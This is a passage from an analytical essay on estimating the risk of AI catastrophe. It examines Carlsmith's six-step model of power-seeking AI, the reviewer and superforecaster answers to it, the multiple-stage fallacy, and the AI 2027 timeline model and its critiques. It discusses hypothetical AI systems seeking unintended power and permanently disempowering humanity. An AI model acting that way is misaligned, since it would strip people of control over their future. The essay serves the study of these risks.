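|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

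For 2050 and 2100, the models' forecasts are more pessimistic than those of human experts told to assume rapid progress. The forecasts differ too much to justify figures like 12.3%. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the three forecasts other than Opus 5's must all fall between 4.5% and 7.5%. Those three may cluster because two companies built all four systems, or because the models learned from much the same writing about AI risk and repeat its conclusions.

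Harford, writing a little later, reported a figure below 5% for 2050. If the median moved that far in a few weeks without major news, the change roughly indicates the method's precision in the metrologist's sense, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. This is easier to check with weekly runs than with a tournament that takes months to organise.

The case for trusting the models is based on shorter-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions answered so far tend to cover short periods and have plentiful data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions,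 and describes two areas where it is weaker.

One weak area is AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' seven famous Millennium Problems that year. It solved one in September. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had. The other weak area is conditional forecasting. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO nevertheless publishes conditional results. When the models assumed unusually fast progress over the next six months, their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Nothing in the models' record supports reporting that factor to two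 decimal places.

AIRO also tracks smaller harms, including epidemics and cyber incidents that kill 100,000 people or do $220 billion in damage. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from losses of this kind. LEAP's answers show how the inference could work. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. If such events arrive at random, those chances imply about 48 of the smaller kind for every one of the larger. If their frequency also falls steadily as the death toll rises, each tenfold increase in deaths would make an event only about 40% rarer, and more than half of the events that killed 50 people would kill at least 500.

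People could check that prediction. If the first ten such events each killed fewer than 500, the experts' 2% would look far too high. The calculation is crude, partly because the smaller category includes purely financial disasters. It also assumes that all AI harms follow a single pattern, and ten small accidents would not reassure someone who fears a system that deliberately seizes power.

### What rounding costs

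The best evidence for fine-grained probabilities is still Friedman and colleagues' study of geopolitical forecasts. Rounding reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters most, so their finer distinctions carried information. Hickman gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where she worked. The crowd's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing flat denials. Russia invaded on 24 February.

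Numbers also let readers find inconsistencies that a word like "negligible" would hide, including one in Hickman's own essay. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the risk, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

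The rounding result may not extend to extinction forecasts, partly because of how forecasts are scored. Friedman and colleagues used the Brier score, which squares each error, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster's probability is correct, rounding it adds the square of the change to the expected score. Rounding 55% to 50% adds 0.0025, while rounding 0.38% to 1% adds only about 0.00004, although it makes the risk 2.6 times as large. A study that measures accuracy this way could find that rounding small probabilities barely reduces accuracy, even where the difference would matter enormously to a government.

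The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, a forecast of 0.38% scores 5.6, and a forecast of zero scores infinity. Both rules are "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

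Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the infinite penalty pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the true risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The best report under either rule is the weighted average, about 1%. That is still the right probability for a bet, so it is hard to call it inflated. But a single figure conveys little about a belief that covers several powers of ten.

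### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record could ever reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They base this on a comparison between a perfect forecaster, F, and a second forecaster, G, who gives the same forecasts as F but never goes below 1%. They assume that the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By their calculation, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

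Those figures depend on F and G answering different questions. F's score then varies because of luck on every question, including the 99% on which G would have given the same answer. The standard deviation of a single score is about 0.3, which is far larger than G's disadvantage.

If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so the luck on those questions cancels out. G's minimum forecast is ε = 0.01. On a question with true probability *p* below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, the disadvantage is ε³/3, or about 0.00000033. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about ε²/√3, or 0.000058, several thousand times smaller than 0.3.

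Over *N* questions, F's expected lead grows in proportion to *N*, while the luck grows only with its square root. F is 95% likely to be ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

*N* = 3 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 81,000.

Under the logarithmic rule, the average disadvantage is about ε²/4 and the standard deviation about ε/2, so

*N* = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 108,000.

Both results are approximate because they depend on a few events. Among 81,000 questions, about 810 have a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that eight of those events will happen, but on average only four do. Still, roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's logarithmic figure and ten million times fewer than their Brier figure.

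A human forecaster still could not make 100,000 forecasts. People in the rounding study averaged about 485 each. But only the rare events matter for the comparison, so an organiser who asked only about those would need around 1,000 questions, which AI forecasters could answer easily. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 independent events will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systematic overestimation of rare risks is undetectable is therefore wrong as a general statement.

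Their point about similarity still holds. A good record on 1,000 rare events, such as bank failures and volcanic eruptions, would show that a forecaster does not exaggerate small risks in general, but it might reveal little about the same person's view of AI. To tell a true rate of 0.38% from one of 0.5% at the same level of confidence, a forecaster would need even more events, about 7,000, all independent and comparable to human extinction by AI.

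## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, splits the path to catastrophe into six claims and gives each a probability. He tried to show every step behind his estimate, which readers cannot see in a panel's median. He considers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people permanently lose control of them. He counts an outcome as existential if it drastically reduces what human civilisation could become, so a future in which people survive can still qualify.

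### The six claims

Each probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true.

1. By 2070, people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. These systems will also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. (65%)
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. (40%)
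4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. (95%)

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six claims, such as one caused by a system that someone built out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

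Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. He considered the claims too loosely worded for a prediction market, and he gave probabilities mainly because he thought they conveyed his view better than a phrase like "significant risk". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for the six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also felt that the whole story was "a very specific way things could go". Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

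In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new values for the six steps, so readers cannot see which ones account for the increase. Small changes would be enough to double the original 5%. For example, 74%, 91%, 46%, 74%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10%, and nobody has evidence that could separate those values from the original ones. Progress in AI since 2021 could also raise the estimate. Carlsmith invited readers to replace his 65% for the first claim with their own forecast, and someone who now treats the first two claims as certain and keeps his other values gets 9.9%.

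### What other people answered

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for rough probabilities on the same claims. Carlsmith published twelve reviewers' answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which he later updated. Six reviewers put the overall risk at 2% or less and six at 3.5% or more, so his 5% is not far from the middle. But the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave more than 77%.

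In 2023 Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares their medians with his own answers. The table below adds the lowest and highest answers from the reviewers, leaving out one anonymous reviewer whose answers were incomplete and partly ambiguous. Soares's values for the separate steps come from his written review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

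| Claim | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 90% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 95% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
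| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | >77% | 1% |

The separate steps show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree, which the overall figures cannot. Carlsmith's first four answers imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, close to the roughly 10% implied by the superforecasters' medians. They disagree much more about whether damage on this scale would lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the chance at 38%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. Part of that gap is not about AI, because Carlsmith regards the last of the six claims as largely a question of ethics. He changed his view only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' estimates, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much.

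Thorstad's tiny figure also comes mostly from two steps. He assigned a probability of 0.1% to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build and 0.5% to the loss of human power. These two estimates alone make his product 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, so a critic of his figure can start with them.

Smaller differences between estimates deserve less attention. The AI researcher Rohin Shah worked through the six claims without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. In the Alignment Newsletter, he called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

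### How errors compound

Errors compound across Carlsmith's six steps, as they did across the three guesses behind the 3.72% attack figure. If each probability were 20% lower in relative terms (52% instead of 65%, for example), the product would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. If each were 20% higher, with the 95% capped at 100%, the product would rise to 13.5%, about 10 times the lower result.

The higher case is not possible as stated, because it would raise the final step from 95% to 114%. With that step capped at 100%, the product is 13.5%, still ten times the lower result.

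Six independent errors of 20% in random directions would partly cancel out, typically leaving the product off by a factor of about 1.6. But one person's errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who trusts governments and companies too much will probably underestimate both the chance of a huge accident and the chance that it gets out of control.

### When the steps share a cause

A different mistake is possible even when the probability of each step, taken alone, is right. Imagine three steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. The world is either "hard", in which case each step has a probability of 0.9, or "easy", in which case each has a probability of 0.1. Nobody knows which, and the two are equally likely. Each step then has an average probability of 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5³ = 0.125. The true figure is

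½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365,

nearly three times as high. The averages mislead because the steps tend to happen together or not at all.

Conditional probabilities fix this. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, the world is nine times as likely to be hard as easy, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If both happen, the world is almost certainly hard, and the third step has a probability of 0.89. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives 0.365 again.

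Safeguards can also fail from shared causes. *What are the odds?* (2025) points out that a risk model may count four layers of protection when there are really only two, because one layer can fail whenever another does. If each layer had an even chance of failing, four independent layers would all fail about 6% of the time, while two would both fail 25% of the time.

Dependence can also lower the risk. A $1 trillion accident might frighten governments into acting, which would make a complete loss of human power less likely. In replies printed inside Soares's review, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that kills 50 million people before anyone stops it. He thinks countries might respond with research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change minds, but he doubts it will happen, because few systems could do that much harm and still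 be stopped. He expects the world to waste any smaller warning, as he thinks it did with Covid. They therefore disagree about whether the fourth step makes the fifth more or less likely, and by how much.

Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, so he avoided the simple mistake of multiplying averages. It is harder to tell whether he and his reviewers adjusted their estimates enough at each step.

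### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares and has long warned about advanced AI, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people rarely raise their estimates for later stages enough to account for the earlier ones having been passed. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about a 50% chance, and arrived at an overall chance of 2%. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

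Once Trump had won four stages, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had pictured in August. Yudkowsky thinks that people find it very hard to make this adjustment in advance, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than living through it. People also tend to assign middling probabilities to each stage, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. They also overlook other ways to reach the same outcome.

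One election can't show how common the error is, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied many probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He admitted that it is "really hard" to imagine that several steps have already succeeded and take in what that would mean. But he pointed out that businesses often estimate sales in stages, from the first visit to the purchase, and do much better than by guessing the total. However, a business can count how many customers complete each stage, which nobody can do for cryonics or AI catastrophe.

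Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflected its multi-step format. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the overall estimate drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares then tested himself. His quick answers for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With all six steps he got 69%, although he was on guard against the bias.

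Carlsmith had also tried the shorter version, giving the three steps 65%, 35% and 20%, which again makes about 5%. This isn't good evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because the two estimates weren't independent. He had tried to keep his answers consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival, so that humanity is safe if any one of the claims is false. Soares objected that this version raises the estimate for survival by giving humanity six ways to survive. He suggested trying an argument in which survival requires several things at once, such as 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without meeting all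 three conditions, so the structure of that argument is itself in doubt.

His broader reply is that some events do require many things to go a certain way. His example is the claim that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone judging that claim should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to make any shared cause its own step. If Trump's talent as a campaigner drove all six stages, for instance, a good model would include a step for that talent. Carlsmith thinks that three steps are close to the minimum for AI: advanced systems have to arrive, making them safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. This is a fair defence of using steps, but it does not show that his conditional probabilities were high enough. He told Soares that he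 was considering changing the fifth one because disasters above $1 trillion and a total loss of control might go together more often than he had assumed.

A detailed chain can also bias estimates upwards. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a vivid story to be more likely than one of its parts, even though each added detail can only make the whole less likely. Someone who has read six plausible steps towards disaster may find the ending easier to believe. Yudkowsky recommends adding alternative routes, but *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of ways for something to happen can also inflate its estimated probability.

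Comparing overall and step-by-step estimates from the same people shows that the format matters. The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%, but their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the product of medians need not equal the median overall estimate. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an overall figure of 65%, while his six answers multiply to 44%. Soares would take these gaps as a sign that multiplying gives answers that are too low. They could equally mean that the overall figures are too high, because a vivid story could have raised them, so the comparison cannot show which format is more accurate.

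### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Earlier estimates had all multiplied single numbers. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), by a health economist, replaced them with a range of answers. It later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The economist searched online forums for models that put a probability on every step towards an AI catastrophe and found eleven: Carlsmith's report and ten of its reviews.

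The economist then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The six questions were adapted from Carlsmith's but assumed that someone had already invented advanced AI and had no 2070 deadline, so the results aren't comparable with his 5%. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

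The next stage used a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times, and each run produced a simulated "world" with its own level of risk. The geometric mean of these risks was 1.6%. The median was close to 3%, and about 5% of the worlds had a risk of 50% or more.

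These averages differ because high and low picks don't cancel out when probabilities are multiplied. Four picks of 60% and one of 10% make 1.3%, and a sixth pick of 100% can't raise that at all. One low answer is enough to make a world look safe, while a dangerous world needs high answers throughout. Most of the results therefore bunch near zero, and a few very high ones pull up the simple average, which was about 9.6%. (Independent picks do not lower a simple average, so the gap between 9.6% and 18.7% presumably comes from how the economist averaged the survey answers.)

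The simple average gives the chance of catastrophe, provided that the worlds and their weights are right. In the earlier example, the risk was 0.729 in the hard world and 0.001 in the easy one. The simple average, 0.365, is the share of cases that would end in catastrophe if people faced that situation many times. The geometric mean is only 0.027, and anyone who repeatedly sold bets on catastrophe at that price would lose money.

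The comparison with aliens fails here because an average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be an even chance of none. Each simulated AI world, however, already has a probability of catastrophe, and averaging those probabilities gives the overall chance.

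A commenter on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what kind of bet could justify a geometric mean over worlds. Another replied that there are decent arguments for a geometric mean of odds when combining several people's forecasts, though Ord, who had helped devise the simulation method, was among those who had disputed them. Combining forecasts is different from averaging over possible worlds, and the survey blurs the two by treating each mixture of people's opinions as a possible world.

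The economist did not want readers to dwell on the 1.6% and thought the spread mattered more. The economist argued that funders should try to find out whether the risk is very low or very high, because the two cases call for different policies. That advice is more defensible than the 1.6% estimate. The economist was still seriously concerned and considered even a 1.6% risk too high.

The method's main weakness is that it picks each answer independently. It can combine a pessimist's high answer to one question with an optimist's low answer to the next, so fewer of its combinations have high answers to every question. The economist acknowledged that the method is very fragile when the steps are related, and later tried keeping each person's answers together, which raised the simple average from 9.6% to 17.3%. The problem doesn't show up in the geometric mean, because the geometric mean of a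 product always equals the product of the geometric means, however closely the steps are related. In the example of the hard and easy worlds, it would be 0.027 with or without the shared cause.

The data are weak as well. The respondents came from communities already interested in AI risk, and they did not all understand "alignment" the same way. The economist changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, and conceded that some respondents had ignored the possibility of other catastrophes happening first. Restricting the simulation to the self-described experts, or using adjusted answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, cut the share of worlds with a risk below 3% from about half to between 35% and 40%.

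Even a better survey would measure how much people disagree, not how uncertain they should be. If forty-two people had all read the same mistaken article, they might give nearly identical answers, and the simulation would show very little uncertainty. If a few more sceptics had responded, the simulation would have produced more safe worlds, even though nothing about AI had changed.

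## The AI 2027 timeline model

The first of Carlsmith's six steps concerned whether people could build advanced AI by 2070. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a much earlier date. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then builds superintelligence in 2027. AI goes on to take over the economy, and whether it kills everyone depends on what governments do. When Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, announced the scenario, they described the team as "highly uncertain". Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

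Estimates of near-term AI risk depend on when dangerous systems are expected to arrive. Suppose someone thinks that AI able to replace the best programmers would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe soon after it arrived. If it has a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, the risk from an arrival in that period is 11%, and if it has a 30% chance, the risk is 6%. Both arrival figures come from the AI 2027 model, the first from before it was corrected and the second from after. The corrections would nearly halve this person's estimate of near-term risk, even though their view of how dangerous AI is had not changed.

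The year in the title was not the authors' median forecast, the date by which they thought arrival was as likely as not. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on the main points, and that it is debatable whether this meant the median or the mode. The mode, the single most likely year, can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as this one did.

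### How the model produced a date

The supporting document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". Such a system handles any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

The simpler of its two methods starts from work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times people on a set of tasks to measure how long each task is, then finds the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 15 minutes. Lifland judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose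 six weeks.

Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16.3 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, so a steady trend would get there in 73 months, in spring 2031. They also gave substantial weight (45% in Lifland's case) to a "superexponential" trend, which would take 37 months because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

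They then added a few months for making the system fast and cheap, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. A Monte Carlo simulation that varied most of the inputs gave Lifland a median of August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

The other method, which Lifland preferred, estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for each remaining gap. To estimate the gap for working without outside feedback, Lifland multiplied rough ranges together, had an AI model do the arithmetic, and accepted the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed "roughly right". His median for that gap was 6 months, while professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave 18.3. This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028. He set his overall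 forecast later, at 2030, to allow for things that neither method covered.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast had described its superexponential curve only in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

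*T* × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take no longer than *T*/α. With *T* at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 even if AI doesn't speed up research. Using the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, titotal got a complex number.

Neither the starting horizon nor the required one appears in *T*/α. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the public code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on a steady trend but delay Lifland's 10-year horizon by only eight months on the superexponential curve.

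The value of α matters far more. Lowering it from 10% to 5% delays the same horizon by 14 months, and setting it to zero delays the horizon by three years. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic gave no specific reason for choosing 10%, and their original simulation never varied it. The choice of curve still matters after the research speed-ups are included. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the original model's median inputs give January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the steady one.

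Lifland and Jurkovic had some reasons to expect faster doublings. METR's recent data showed a speed-up, and they thought that someone who can do a one-month task needs little extra skill for a two-month one. Titotal replied that a recent speed-up is compatible with many curves, and that AI has fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training, but this pointed towards slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

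### Two curves through the same data

Titotal then fitted two curves to METR's measurements. One has the same form as the AI 2027 curve, with new values for *T* and α. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", also speeds up but never becomes infinite. If *t* is the number of years since spring 2025, they are

AI 2027 form: 9.5 minutes × (1 − 0.2174*t*)^(−7.92)

quadexp: 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17*t* + 0.1*t*²).

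The table shows the time horizons that these equations give.

| Date | AI 2027 form | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Spring 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Spring 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Spring 2027 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Spring 2029 | about 800 working years | about 5 working weeks |

METR had only 11 data points, too few to distinguish 33 seconds from 37, but the curves reach Lifland's 10-year horizon in late 2028 and mid-2031 respectively. Raising the required horizon to 1,200 years, the top of his range, adds about six months on the AI 2027 form and almost two years on quadexp.

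titotal got arrival dates ranging from mid-2026 to never by trying other curves and using other excuses to ignore data points that didn't fit. METR had extrapolated a plain exponential, which titotal thought was the right choice given so little data.

### The published graph

Many readers saw the forecast in a graph of time horizons curving steeply upwards through METR's data, but the model's code had not produced that graph. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the code used 10%. The graph also showed the latest AI model at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest ones, which fitted the curve badly. Members of the team later plotted new AI models on versions of the graph and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland told titotal that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After comparing it with simulation runs,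 he agreed that it didn't represent them.

The RE-Bench method had a similar problem. The document fitted a curve to past scores and predicted that AI would reach the target in 2026, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen separately. Lifland said the fitted curve had "informed" those dates. Titotal at first accused the AI 2027 team of leaving the chosen dates out of the document, then found them in a table and apologised.

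### The authors' reply

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. They responded in full in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. After they fixed every problem the two critics found, along with a few they found themselves, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

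One of those problems was a coding error that had brought the date forward by about nine months. The model assumed that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. Halfway between, research should have been 1.87 times as fast, but the code gave 3.06. Titotal had noticed a symptom of the error by running the model backwards, which implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was between 3% and 30%. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve matched past data much better. The authors admitted that this was luck, since they had not checked the match before publishing.

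They defended the curve itself, and said they should have given it more than 45%. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good reason to expect a superexponential curve eventually, but it doesn't show when the faster growth starts or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate the strength by judging how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his judgments meant for the model. His answers implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He chose 8% for the next model, which still rests on intuition, though readers can now see how he arrived at it.

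The authors also answered the nanosecond test. They argued that doubling speed depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds would require a first doubling of about 16 years and would delay everything by roughly 160 years. That resolves the paradox, but it makes the date depend even more on the current doubling time. The estimates that Lifland and Jurkovic drew on ranged from 2.5 to 7.5 months, which puts the point of infinity between 25 and 75 months away.

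Their broader defence was that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to act as if advanced AI is either close or far off, even if they refuse to put a number on it. Titotal advised people to make plans that work however AI turns out. The authors agreed, but said such plans must also work if AI arrives early. *The practical value of flawed models* also defended imperfect forecasts, although its author distrusted the superexponential curve and had set its probability to almost zero when trying out the code.

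Writing the model down helped, because nobody could have found a nine-month coding error in an intuition. But this benefit is to people who use the model to think, and it doesn't show that a reader who sees only "2027" is better off than one who hears "we think it could be soon".

### New models, new dates

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Lifland's median was mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. With a plain exponential curve and his other inputs unchanged, Kokotajlo's model gave 2034.

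With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted the original milestone for December 2031, five years later than the old model had with its superexponential curve. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Another year came from including the computing power needed for experiments. AI Futures Project said that such changes to the model had moved its views more than new evidence about AI had.

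The dates soon moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the automated coder in mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including how far its dates depended on the shape of the curve. It now favoured a method based on coding uplift, here meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. In the simplest form of this method, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at fixed intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that it would be 20 when the automated coder arrived,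 and that the doubling time was 5 months. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, the date would be a year later.

This is an improvement, because a better measurement of current uplift would change the date. AI Futures Project was also encouraged that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

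### Was it theater?

One test for quantification theater is whether readers can recover the judgments behind a number. The AI 2027 model passes for anyone willing to read its code, which is only about 300 lines long. Titotal, Johnson and a Reddit user found its faults because the authors had published the code and listed most of the inputs. Most of the audience saw only a date, a story and a graph that the code hadn't produced. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the authors added a prominent warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment."

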